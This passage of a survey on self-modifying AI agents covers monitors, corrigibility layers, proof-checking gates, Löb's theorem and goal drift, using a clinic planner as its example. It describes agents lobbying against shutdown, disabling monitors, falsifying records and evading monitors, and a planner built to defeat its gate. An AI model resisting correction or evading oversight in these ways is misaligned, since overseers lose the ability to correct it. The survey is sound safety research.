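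min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the largest possible total is 100. The bound is negligible at step 101, at about 0.027. It rises to about 1.5 at step 501 and reaches its ceiling of 100 at about step 918. The bound can reach its ceiling sooner if the agent discounts more heavily. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the ceiling is 10, and the bound reaches it at about step 67.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. They imagine a chain of policies, each of which picks the next. The policies do everything right up to a certain step and everything wrong after it. The wrong actions come so late that, judged from step 1, the whole chain counts as nearly optimal.

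This is a worst case. The argument doesn't show that an ordinary ε-optimiser will pick such a chain, and the loss might be smaller in a model where large errors are rarer than small ones. The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe, so an agent could do much worse early on after a bad observation that was improbable enough. The growing loss matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. A manager who really valued next year's patients at the agent's discount rate would have lost at most 0.01 by her own values. But designers often use discounting to make planning easier, not because they think later patients matter less.

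Errors of knowledge, by contrast, don't compound through self-modification. Suppose the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε = 0.01 at each step. It can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100. This bound is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, because the agent picks successors that perfectly optimise the same slightly wrong utility function. Somewhat wrong beliefs about the world and overly heavy discounting don't compound either.

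A constant loss can still be large. If the agent's predicted probabilities are off by up to 0.01 at each step, the bound on the loss with γ = 0.99 is about 99.5 out of 100, and the paper proves that the worst case is at least half of that. Small forecasting errors add up over a long plan whether or not the agent rewrites itself.

### What a fixed monitor would add

A monitor is redundant if it applies the same standard as the perfect realistic agent it monitors. Such a monitor could be more useful for an ε-optimiser. Neither set of theorems includes a monitor, so any conclusion about its effect has to be inferred from them.

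Suppose a monitor keeps a copy of the original policy and puts it back every k steps. Tětek and colleagues prove that restoring the original policy costs at most ε compared with leaving the current one in place, provided the original is still within ε of optimal in the situation where the monitor restores it. Restoration can gain far more than that if the current policy has gone bad. If this condition always holds, each cycle can add at most ε to the total loss, and later cycles count for less:

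ε + γᵏ × ε + γ²ᵏ × ε + … = ε / (1 − γᵏ).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and a restoration every 100 steps, the bound on the loss is about 0.016 at the moment of restoration. The loss can grow to about 0.043 just before the next restoration, but it stays below that level however long the agent runs. Without the monitor, the bound reaches 100.

Restoring the policy more often isn't always better. If the monitor restores it at every step, the same formula gives 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. For example, the original policy might make one mistake worth 0.01 and then hand over to a flawless successor. If the monitor keeps restoring the original, the agent repeats that mistake forever.

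*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether a program that has some property now will still have it after its next self-modification, so no gate can judge every change correctly. A monitor that restores a stored copy also avoids this problem, because it can overwrite the successor without predicting anything about it.

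But the calculation assumes that the original planner will still be nearly optimal years later, when the clinic's suppliers and vaccines may be different. It also assumes that the planner had no wrong beliefs or badly written goals to begin with. Either assumption might not hold for the clinic, and if the second is false, the monitor will restore the original fault.

The monitor also has to keep working, but an agent that discounts the future may accept a plan that eventually disables it. With γ = 0.99, an ε-optimiser could accept a plan that disables the monitor at step 918 and loses everything afterwards, because a loss of 100 at that step, discounted to the present, is slightly less than 0.01. The agent would also need a way to disable the monitor. Tětek and colleagues assume unlimited self-modification, but they remark that an agent with only a limited ability to change itself may achieve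 almost unlimited change over a longer time by working through its environment. So a lock that keeps the planner away from the monitor this month may not keep it away after ten years of ordering equipment and emailing staff.

The on-policy limit creates a further problem for a monitor that blocks actions. If the monitor stops an order that the planner expected to go through, the planner can end up in a situation that its own choices would never have produced. Theorem 16 does not cover a successor's behavior there unless the planner included the possibility of a veto in its predictions when it chose that successor.

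### Holtman's safety layer

Another approach is to make the agent's own goal include obedience to correction. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) does this with a safety layer that modifies the agent's reward function. A corrigible agent doesn't resist when authorised people try to change its goals or shut it down. In the terms used for the clinic's routine, the safety layer supplies reward rather than watching the agent as a separate component.

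Holtman's example is a factory agent that earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. When the public decides to end petrol cars, it presses a button, after which each new petrol car earns −2. The agent switches to electric cars once the button is pressed, but until then it has a reason to delay the press and can divert some of its production into lobbying against it. In simulations, an all-knowing agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. With enough lobbying power, it delayed the press for the factory's whole lifetime of 25 steps.

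The layer adds a one-off payment at the moment of the press:

f = V(normal) − V(stop).

V(normal) is the reward the agent would have received if nobody had pressed the button, and V(stop) is the reward it expects from obeying from now on. Suppose these are 20 and 10. The agent receives a compensating reward of 10 and then another 10 from obeying, which adds up to the 20 it would have received without the press. It gains nothing by changing when the button is pressed, and in the simulations the lobbying disappeared.

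The agent would protect this layer from its own self-modifications. Suppose it could secretly change the stop rule before the press so that its successor would keep building petrol cars. The agent judges that future by its present reward function, as a realistic agent does. The payment would still be 10, but the petrol cars would earn, say, −15 under the original stop rule. The total would be −5, compared with 20 if the agent left the rule alone, so it leaves the rule alone. Holtman proves a general version of this result.

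The proof holds only if there is some chance that somebody will press the button. If the agent were certain that nobody would, the stop rule wouldn't affect its score, so it would have no reason to keep the rule. The proof also compares two otherwise equivalent actions, so it doesn't cover cases where somebody offers the agent a reward for making the change. Holtman tested that case with an imaginary cat that offers extra petrol cars in return for removing the payment f. The agent refused four cars and accepted six, after which its successor went back to lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006, which is consistent with 5,000 petrol cars being worth 10,000 points. With a very large penalty, the agent may use a great deal of its resources to protect itself from meteorites, and anyone who threatens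 to alter its reward function can extort a few cars from it even if the threat isn't very credible.

The wider proof that the agent is corrigible rests on three constraints:

- At each step, the agent's chosen action leaves its reward function intact.
- The rewards don't depend on which of the reward functions the agent is running.
- The rest of the world reacts in the same way whichever one it is running.

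The first of these comes close to assuming the very thing a designer would most like to know. Holtman thinks some version of it is unavoidable, since no agent can stay corrigible in a world that can scramble its reward function. Without the third, the agent has an incentive to build a device that sabotages electric car production only when it detects an agent running the bare stop rule. The real agent never runs the bare rule, so the device doesn't affect the real factory. It does lower V(stop) in the calculation, which makes the payment larger. Holtman gives a more complicated design that doesn't need the third constraint.

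The layer also doesn't automatically protect everything the agent needs in order to obey. Before the press, the basic agent wouldn't give up a single car to save the equipment it would later need for electric cars, so Holtman added a penalty for letting that ability fall too low. The basic agent was also indifferent to building a second factory that didn't respond to the button. The penalty fixed this too, except for a factory that makes only petrol engines, because the stop rule counts finished cars. Tampering with the button must also use up physical resources, because the agent would disable it if doing so produced even slightly more cars.

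Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that Holtman's approach needs restrictive assumptions about what the agent can take into account. Hudson instead proposes letting the agent refuse any update without penalty, so that it has no reason to prevent updates. For each action, the agent receives the reward it predicts it would get if it refused the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose that walking straight to a target and refusing shutdown is worth 10, and taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. Under the new rule, walking straight there and accepting shutdown is worth 10 plus the bonus, so the agent does that. The agent also considers only its immediate reward, which removes its reason to preserve its goal for later.

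Hudson proves that this makes nearly any goal corrigible. The further claim that it does not reduce performance holds only if two agents taking the same action cause the same outcomes whatever their internal goals, an assumption closely related to Holtman's third constraint. In an experiment with language models, adding a version of the idea to the prompt sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

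Holtman's and Hudson's designs handle correction much better than the plain realistic agent. They also leave goal preservation up to the people who control the button. A corrigible clinic agent will accept a bad update from the manager as readily as a good one if it comes through the proper channel.

### Whether advanced agents will have a fixed goal

Everything so far assumes that an agent has a definite goal to judge changes by. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist questioned this assumption in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. Writers on AI safety often picture an advanced AI as a collection of abilities inside a "wrapper", an outermost loop that uses those abilities to pursue one goal that nothing inside can alter. Nostalgebraist accepted that an agent with a wrapper would protect its goal, but asked why the wrapper would appear at all. Humans can plan across many areas of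 life without one, and their goals change over the years, often in ways they welcome.

The best reply in that discussion is that an agent can move towards a stable goal without already having one. Suppose Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, and each keeps undoing the other's work. Both would do better if the switching stopped, so human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, and the two might even agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. Similarly, the earlier and later selves of an AI whose goals shift over time disagree about which goal to keep, but each would prefer a stable goal to endless conflict.

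This shows that a sufficiently capable agent would have some incentive to settle on fixed goals, but not how strong that incentive is. A later commenter on nostalgebraist's question expected it to be tiny compared with the influence of training, and pointed out that the same argument seems to predict that humans are automatically strategic, which they obviously aren't. Another participant suggested that learning systems have a range of values that apply in different situations. On this view, a system can draw on its existing values to adopt a new one for unfamiliar circumstances, and then to keep the new value from dominating the rest, much as people adopt a moral theory but reject its more alarming conclusions. The system would then approve of the change by its old goals, which is hard to represent in a model with one utility function.

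The werewolf argument is persuasive about where an agent that can already plan its own future well is heading, but much less so about the systems that come before it. Even if the argument is right, it implies only that the agent will end up with a stable goal, which might be the werewolf's. The timing of a monitor would then matter a great deal for the clinic. While the planner's goals are still shifting, a monitor that consistently rewards or blocks certain behaviour could affect which goal the planner settles on. Once the planner has settled on a goal and started protecting it, it is Everitt's realistic agent and will resist correction if that goal is the wrong one.

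## Checkers that must approve every change, including changes to themselves

An agent that judges changes by its current goal still has to know what each change will do, and the clinic's planner can only guess. A stricter design forbids any change until the agent has a mathematical proof that the change is worth making. The gate is then a proof checker, which can be a very short program because it only has to confirm that each line of a proof is an axiom (a statement the system takes as given) or follows from earlier lines by a known rule. The changeable upper level has to find the proof, which may take great ingenuity. Such a checker seems an ideal fixed monitor except when it has to approve a change to itself, or to an agent that will keep relying on it.

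### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out the best-known design of this kind. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formulas can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One acts in the world, as the clinic's planner does. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the costs of computation, the possible behaviour of the environment and the utility function. Since the axioms cover the machine's own code, it can prove theorems about what it will do. A rewrite then takes four steps:

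1. The proof searcher runs a small program that writes a candidate rewrite and builds a proof line by line. Its instructions allow it to add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observation of the machine's own state, but not to insert an invalid line.
2. A routine called check() examines the last line, which must have the form u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t). Here u is the expected utility according to the current utility function.
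3. If the line has this form and there is still time before t, check() sets a switch, waits until t has passed and hands control to the rewrite.
4. The rewrite replaces whatever code its author, the proof searcher, wrote it to replace.

The proof only has to show which of the two utilities is higher, not their exact values. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's own subroutines. If the machine will run for a long time, the speedup is obviously worth the moment it takes to install.

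"Don't switch" means continuing to run the present code, including the search. Suppose the clinic's machine finds a modest improvement to its forecasts on Monday, but installing it would get in the way of a much better one that the machine would probably find on Thursday. The modest improvement then fails the test, even though it is better than never changing the planner. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes the test "globally optimal" because it beats waiting for any alternative the search might produce later.

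The Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher, its axioms and the check() routine. It can even change its utility function if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. The hardware protects only a few items, such as the clock and the store for incoming data, and no software is fixed. The Gödel machine is therefore close to Everitt's realistic agent, but with proof in place of perfect foresight.

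The machine keeps its checker only as long as the checker is useful. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete its proof searcher in environments where the most rewarding thing to do is to repeat one pleasurable action as fast as possible. If the clinic's utility function counted only what the stock records show, the machine might validly prove that it should replace its planner with a routine that falsifies the records. A proof also applies only to the clinic as the axioms describe it, so even a perfect checker can approve a bad change if an axiom is false.

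### Löb's theorem and the obstacle to self-trust

Schmidhuber argues that one proof covers all later rewrites, because the utility of a rewrite includes everything that follows from it. This makes the proof demanding, because if the new code will also approve its own changes by proof, the machine has to show in advance that those later approvals will turn out well.

A consistent checker can't prove in general that whatever its own proof system proves is true. It therefore can't complete the natural argument for approving new code, which is that the new code will make only changes it has proved safe, and whatever it proves is true, so its changes will be safe.

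The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" for any statement P, it can already prove P itself.

Suppose that ordering £14,000 of gloves is unsafe. A checker that could prove that all its own proofs are reliable would, in particular, prove "if this system proves that the glove order is safe, then the glove order is safe". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that the glove order is safe. The same reasoning works for any other order, and for 0 = 1, so such a checker would approve everything.

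The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves "if this system proves P, then P". If we add the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that the original system does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, since adding "P is false" leads to a contradiction only if the original system proves P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so the original system does prove P.

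Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modification in a 2013 draft on tiling agents, which build successors that share their important properties. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust between such agents as a formal proof that every later agent's conclusions will be true, and the Löbian obstacle as the inability to get that proof.

The obstacle applies to trusting a successor in general, but not to many particular cases. If the clinic's planner knew that its successor would order 100 doses on Monday and nothing else, it could check that order directly. But the point of building a better planner is that it will find orders the present one can't work out in advance. To approve it, the present planner has to reason about whatever the successor might prove, which requires the forbidden step.

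### Trust that runs out

A checker can rely on proofs in a system weaker than its own. Let level 0 be ordinary arithmetic together with the axioms about the clinic. Level 1 adds the principle that whatever level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same principle about level 1, and so on up to level 100. Löb's theorem prevents each level from proving its own reliability, but every level above 0 can prove that the level below it is reliable.

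A checker at level 100 can therefore approve a successor that uses level 99. It reasons that the successor will act only on level-99 proofs and that these proofs are reliable, so the successor's actions will be safe. The level-99 successor can approve one at level 98 in the same way. After 100 replacements, the agent is at level 0 and has no general principle for approving another successor that acts on proofs.

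If the clinic replaced its planner every week, it would reach level 0 in just under two years. Starting at level 1,000 would give it about 19 years. Each new planner would also have a weaker proof system than the last, so it might be faster and better informed yet unable to prove some of the safety theorems that its predecessor could. This is an odd requirement for a system meant to improve itself. The level-0 checker can still approve ordinary orders, but the clinic cannot replace its last planner without outside help.

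Agents that reason probabilistically may avoid this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that the obstacle doesn't apply to them, though he gave no positive result. The paper sketches such results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw its evidence. A probabilistic checker can judge a successor very likely to be right without proving it always right. This guarantee is weaker, because small chances of error can add up over many replacements.

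### Keeping the verifier and replacing the rest

In a 2014 paper on self-reference in self-improving agents, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied a design much more like the clinic's fixed routine. The agent has two parts, a suggester that can be arbitrarily complex and a simple verifier. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof that the action is acceptable, and the verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it does something harmless by default, such as nothing.

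Since the verifier's checks don't depend on the suggester having good goals, it seems that the agent should be free to replace its suggester. Suppose the clinic's planner is the suggester and proposes a better planner to replace it, leaving the verifier unchanged. Installing the new planner is itself an action, so it needs a proof that the results will be acceptable. The proof would be that the new planner can act only through the verifier, which allows only actions with valid proofs of acceptability, so those actions will be acceptable.

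The last step again goes from "there is a proof" to "it is true". Keeping the verifier in place makes it easy to prove which test later actions will face, but it doesn't help prove that actions that pass the test are acceptable. The verifier would have to prove this about the system it uses for its own proofs. A person outside the design may have excellent reasons to trust that system, but the verifier can't prove that it is trustworthy without using a stronger system.

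The designer can drop this demand and have the verifier test each action as it is proposed. The agent could then change its suggester any number of times without moving to a weaker system each time. Even if the suggester were malicious, the agent would still take only actions with valid proofs. If the axioms are true and the proof system is sound, each of those actions meets the standard.

The agent loses the ability to rely on its own future decisions. Suppose the clinic's fridge holds 100 doses, so the planner wants to order 100 now and another 100 on the 15th. The first order makes sense only if the second follows. The verifier can show that any later order will need a proof, but it can't show that a planner that may change will propose the right order. The verifier must therefore either refuse the first order or judge it without regard to the second. A planner could also follow every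 rule without ever offering a valid proof, which would leave the clinic without vaccine.

A single action, such as handing the clinic's purchasing decisions to an outside service, can also bring back the old problem. A verifier that judges actions by their consequences then has to evaluate every later decision the service might make. Checking only the price of the contract avoids this difficulty by ignoring those decisions.

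Simply making an agent trust its future self more can be worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that must do an important task at some point but has no deadline. In the clinic, the task might be replacing an old fridge. On Monday the agent proves that a later version of itself will replace it, so it puts the job off. On Tuesday it puts the job off again, using the same proof. Under a naive repair of the Löbian obstacle, every day's delay can be approved and the fridge never replaced. They call this the procrastination paradox.

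### A planner that defeats its gate

The Löbian obstacle concerns what a checker can prove about itself. A separate limit applies to what any automatic gate can decide about the programs it examines. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, treats every agent as a program and proves that no gate that always finishes can both reject every non-improvement and accept every improvement. The proof uses a very simple score, which is 1 if a program halts on a certain input and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

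In the clinic example, suppose the current planner scores 0 because it always buys gloves, and buying vaccine would score 1. Somebody writes a new planner that contains a copy of the gate. When the new planner starts, it runs the copy on its own code to find out whether the gate accepts it. It buys gloves if the answer is yes and vaccine if the answer is no.

Either answer from the gate is wrong, because accepting the new planner gives the clinic another one that buys gloves, and rejecting it excludes one that would have bought vaccine. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Since the gate has to finish on every input, the planner's copy of it also finishes, and the planner always makes its purchase.

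The same limit applies to other kinds of gate. Moser and colleagues show that it applies to randomized gates, even those allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time, because a deterministic program could work through every sequence of coin tosses and take the more common verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad planner harder to write, but the bad planner still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from its acceptances and rejections. The limit also holds if the gate only has to accept *some* improvement from a list of proposals. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, but that is no reason to think the person will decide correctly.

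A gate can easily meet one half of the requirement, either by rejecting every update so that it never accepts a bad one, or by accepting every update so that it never misses a good one. The Gödel machine's gate is more useful, but it also meets only the first half. Its proof system is sound, so it approves only real improvements, but it must miss infinitely many of them. To prove that a new planner is an improvement, the gate has to prove that the old one scores 0. The old planner may score 0 because it runs forever without buying anything, and no proof system can identify every program that does this.

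These are worst cases, and they don't show that an ordinary gate will often be wrong about ordinary updates. Schmidhuber considered the infinite domains behind such results irrelevant to a machine that faces a limited number of events in its lifetime. The glove-buying planner is contrived, but a proposer that learns to predict its reviewer can move towards the same behaviour without anyone programming it in.

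### Higher scores from worse planners

The guarantees hold again if the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps, considers at most B candidates, and allows a fixed number of steps for generating each one. It can then try them in turn and return the first that scores better than the current agent within the time limit. Any candidate it returns is an improvement on this time-limited score, and if any of the B candidates is an improvement, the gate will find one, as long as the generator produces its candidates in time.

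The glove-buyer's trick also stops working. The gate runs each candidate for up to T steps, so the whole procedure takes longer than T. A planner that tried to run a copy of the gate before deciding what to buy would run out of time and score 0.

But the gate now guarantees improvement only in the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score and lower the true score. For example, the clinic might test its planner on six forecasting tasks and allow one minute for each. The original planner gets all six right but takes two minutes on each, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the planner fast on one task but causes it to fail another.

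| Planner | Right within a minute (measured score) | Right but slow | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

No planner here tries to fool the gate, and the gate applies its own test correctly every time. Comparing each update with the original planner doesn't help, because every update also beats the original's measured score of 0. The loss shows up only when the clinic allows more time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* therefore recommends testing each update with a small budget and occasionally running a test with a larger one. With three minutes per task, the clinic would see at once that its planner had gone from six right answers to three, provided it had kept the original for comparison. It is an open question how fast the loss can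 grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule of larger tests.

### The two-gate rule

Most real gates test an update on a sample of data, so they can also make mistakes by chance. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes accepting an update only if it passes two tests, one for performance and one for flexibility.

The performance test compares the old and new models on validation data, which are cases held back from training. The new model must satisfy

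R̂(new) ≤ R̂(old) − (2ε + τ),

where R̂ is the measured error rate, ε is the most by which a measured rate is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the real improvement the designer wants from each update. Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01. If the old model's measured error is 0.20, the new one must measure 0.15 or less. At worst, the old model's true error is 0.18 and the new one's is 0.17, so there is still an improvement of 0.01. The margin contains ε twice because either measurement could be off.

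The capacity test limits the flexibility of the agent's models, measured by VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases on which a class of models can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the planner predicts from the week's temperature whether the clinic will run short of vaccine. If it can use any polynomial of degree 9, it can match any pattern of shortages over ten different temperatures. A perfect record on ten past weeks would then be no evidence that it can predict the eleventh. Before looking at the validation data, the designer fixes one reference family of models whose VC dimension is capped at K. Every new class of models must lie inside that family.

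The cap has to apply to all the classes the agent could reach, taken together, rather than to each class separately. A class that contains a single prediction rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move freely among such classes can still pick a rule to fit any data it sees.

With high probability, every update that passes both tests lowers the true error by at least τ. This holds for all the updates together, however many the agent tries, because ε covers the whole reference family at once. The risk of a false approval therefore doesn't build up as it would if each test had its own chance of error. The final model's error is also close to the lowest that its own class allows, though a different class in the reference family might do better. Since each accepted update must lower the error by at least τ, the number of accepted updates is limited. If the true error starts at 0.20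 and the best model in the family has an error of 0.05, a τ of 0.01 allows at most 15.

The proof assumes that the data are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change, so results from the summer may be a poor guide to the flu season. The rule protects accurate prediction and the ability to keep learning, which is useful for correcting an agent but isn't the same as keeping its goal. For example, a planner can pass both tests and become very good at predicting which order will earn its daily point.

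An agent that gains from more flexible models has a reason to weaken the cap, so the guarantee holds only if the gate stays fixed or every change to it preserves the cap. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* suggests making the gate immutable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or adding a second gate to check changes to the first. The paper acknowledges that adding a second gate starts a regress it doesn't fully solve.

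### Checking something narrow

The clinic's routine avoids most of these difficulties when it checks whether one order takes the month's spending above £10,000. The check never relies on the assumption that whatever its own system proves is true, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. One can prove in ordinary arithmetic that a faster adding routine gives the same answers as the old one, so a proof-based gate could approve that change to the monitor.

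Checking a narrow subject isn't always this easy. "This order costs less than £10,000" takes one comparison. "This planner will never propose an order above £10,000" is also only about spending, but checking it means accounting for everything the planner might do in any situation. By Rice's theorem, which is close to the result Moser and colleagues prove for gates, no program can decide such questions correctly for every possible planner. The clinic gets a much better guarantee by checking the cost of every purchase before it goes through than by having a gate certify the planner once. As long as no purchase can bypass the check and the invoices are accurate, spending stays below the limit however the planner changes.

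The statistical limits also matter less here, because the routine examines the actual order and doesn't have to generalise from a sample. They matter again if the clinic replaces the addition with a learned model that estimates whether an order looks wasteful.

The loss in the six-task example can occur with even the simplest monitor. A planner can meet the spending limit every month while buying less and less of what patients need, just as the successive planners got faster while getting more answers wrong. Narrowing the check makes it easier to be sure that it works, but leaves more of the clinic's original goal unexamined.

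## Language-model agents that edit their own instructions, memory and code

Most self-modifying agents in use today run on language models, and nobody can write axioms that predict what a language model will do. A gate for such an agent so has to rely on tests instead of proofs, and some agents have no gate at all. The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, stores its memory, connects it to tools and controls what it does next. Experiments show how these agents behave when one part stays fixed and the others change.

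### What these agents can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improvement into changes to the model and changes to the scaffold. Changing the model means updating its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds. This is slow, but the improvement carries across many tasks. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse. If the clinic's planner were a language-model agent, it could change its scaffold by adding "prefer bulk deals" to its instruction file, saving a note about a supplier who delivers late, or writing a small program to compare prices. Its weights would normally stay the same, because a deployed model has no ordinary way to write to them.

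Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, sorts the parts of such an agent into five layers and gives each a score for how hard it is to govern:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05).

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe one. All four range from 0 to 1.

| Layer | What it contains | Ease of observing (o) | Score (g) |
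|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | The model's basic abilities | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | Trained habits, such as refusing harmful requests | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | The file that tells the agent what it is like | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | Notes saved from earlier work | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes | Later training that the agent directs or causes | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose the numbers for illustration, so the ranking is a hypothesis, but the reasoning behind it is sensible. The self-description changes most often, but a reviewer can compare two versions line by line and restore the old one. A reviewer can also read every note in the agent's memory, but can't tell how much a note will influence a later decision. The layers also affect each other. If the planner starts describing itself as a bargain hunter, it will probably save notes about bargains, and those notes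 will remain after the manager deletes the description.

### Restoring the instructions but keeping the memory

Tallam ran a small experiment to test whether this matters. The original self-description told an agent to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. An edited version told it to be concise and decisive and to minimize caveats. In some conditions, the agent also went through a training phase in which users repeatedly asked for speed and confidence, and the agent chose which exchanges to store in memory.

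The agent then used gpt-4.1-mini to write advice on five risky situations with incomplete information, such as a suspicious payment and a possible data breach. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored the advice from 1 to 7 on how strongly it showed the decisive style of the edited description and on how well it matched whichever description was active.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory from training | Edited trait | Match with active description |
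|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Control | Original | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Original | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Editing the description and adding memory raised the trait by 7.0 − 2.0 = 5.0 points. After Tallam restored the original description, the trait was still 5.4 − 2.0 = 3.4 points above the control. The share of the change that survived was therefore

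3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68.

Tallam calls this a hysteresis ratio, borrowing the physicist's word for an effect that outlasts its cause.

The figure of 0.68 is very uncertain because it comes from five tasks and one pair of related models, and Tallam reports no repeated runs or error bars. If the judge had scored a single answer two points lower, the average would have fallen by 0.4 and the ratio by 0.08. The ratio also depends on which score is used. The same calculation gives about 0.65 for the agent's bias towards action and about 0.94 for its loss of thoroughness. Because the edited description alone already reached 7.0, the top of the scale, the experiment can't show whether memory made the edited agent any more decisive.

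The result is harder to interpret because the experiment did not also run the training phase under the agent's original description. In that phase, users explicitly asked the agent to remember that their team valued speed. An agent that had kept its original description might have stored the same requests and become almost as decisive. In that case, the 5.4 would be due mostly to the agent following its users' wishes, not to the edit.

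The experiment does show that restoring an agent's written instructions does not necessarily restore its behaviour. This limits the monitor considered earlier, which periodically restores a saved copy of the original policy. A language-model agent's policy is spread over its instructions, memory, tools and weights, so restoring only the instruction file restores only part of the policy. Clearing the memory as well would remove more of the drift, but the clinic's planner would lose its note about the supplier who delivers late. Tallam recommends comparing the agent's behaviour with a stored profile at regular intervals, because a reviewer who approves edits one at a time can miss their combined effect.

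### Drift under instructions that never change

An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody edits its instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave four models the role of portfolio manager in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, the instructions at the start of the model's input, stated a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The prompt stayed the same throughout the run, while the rest of the input filled up with market updates, emails and the agent's own earlier trades.

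The measure of drift compares each run with a baseline run in which nothing pulls the agent away from its goal. If the agent puts 80% of its available budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift through action is 0.2. Some tests also measured drift through inaction, meaning a failure to sell unsuitable stocks the agent already held.

In one test, agents read news articles and stakeholder emails that favored a competing goal but contained no instruction to adopt it. After 30 simulated quarters, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents whose goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents whose goal was low emissions. Telling agents in the prompt that the assigned goal was their only goal significantly reduced drift for every model.

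Stronger wording helped less when the agent had to change course. In this test the prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then return to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-quarter phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but when the longest phase was combined with pressure from emails and news, it scored 0.72 for failing to sell those it already held. It still named the correct goal whenever the researchers asked, so a monitor that relied on its answers would have missed the problem.

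Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- They replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. For most models drift fell sharply, so the distance between the instruction and the decision was not the main cause.
- They kept the portfolio and the system prompt but emptied the rest of the agent's input. Drift no longer rose with the length of the temporary phase, so a more complicated portfolio was not the cause either.
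- They replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences. The more of these an agent had in its record, the worse it did afterwards, as if it were continuing the pattern.

The most likely explanation is that the models imitated their own past behaviour. The researchers call the evidence from the third test only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. All four models date from 2024, so the scores don't show how far current agents drift.

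The clinic's equivalent would be a planner that buys as cheaply as possible for three months to repair the budget, then keeps doing so after the manager expects it to stop. Its instructions haven't changed, but its record now contains three months of cheap orders. The experiment shows how a fixed instruction differs from a fixed monitor. An instruction affects behaviour only through the model that reads it, and nothing in the agent compared its trades with the written goal. The researchers' drift score made that comparison but could not affect the trades.

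### Test results that go out of date

A gate that tests every new version can catch changes that written instructions fail to prevent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied what happens to the failures it catches. Their agents are small programs that must act only with permission, for example by respecting a user's consent or staying within certain folders. Each history starts with a correct program, the founder. In every generation, a language model edits a program to make it use fewer resources or easier to maintain, and produces two candidates, which the gate tests along with the current program. The language model and the gate's selection rule stay fixed. A separate log records what each program does and counts permitted work, so a program can't pass by refusing everything.

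One of their examples shows how a change in an outside service can make a safe improvement unsafe. The founder checks its permission before every action. An edited version saves the answer and checks again only when the version number of its access token changes, which requires fewer checks and passes every test. Later, the service lets people delegate permissions, and someone higher in the chain of delegation can withdraw one without changing that number. The edited version then keeps acting on permission it no longer has, while the founder still behaves correctly.

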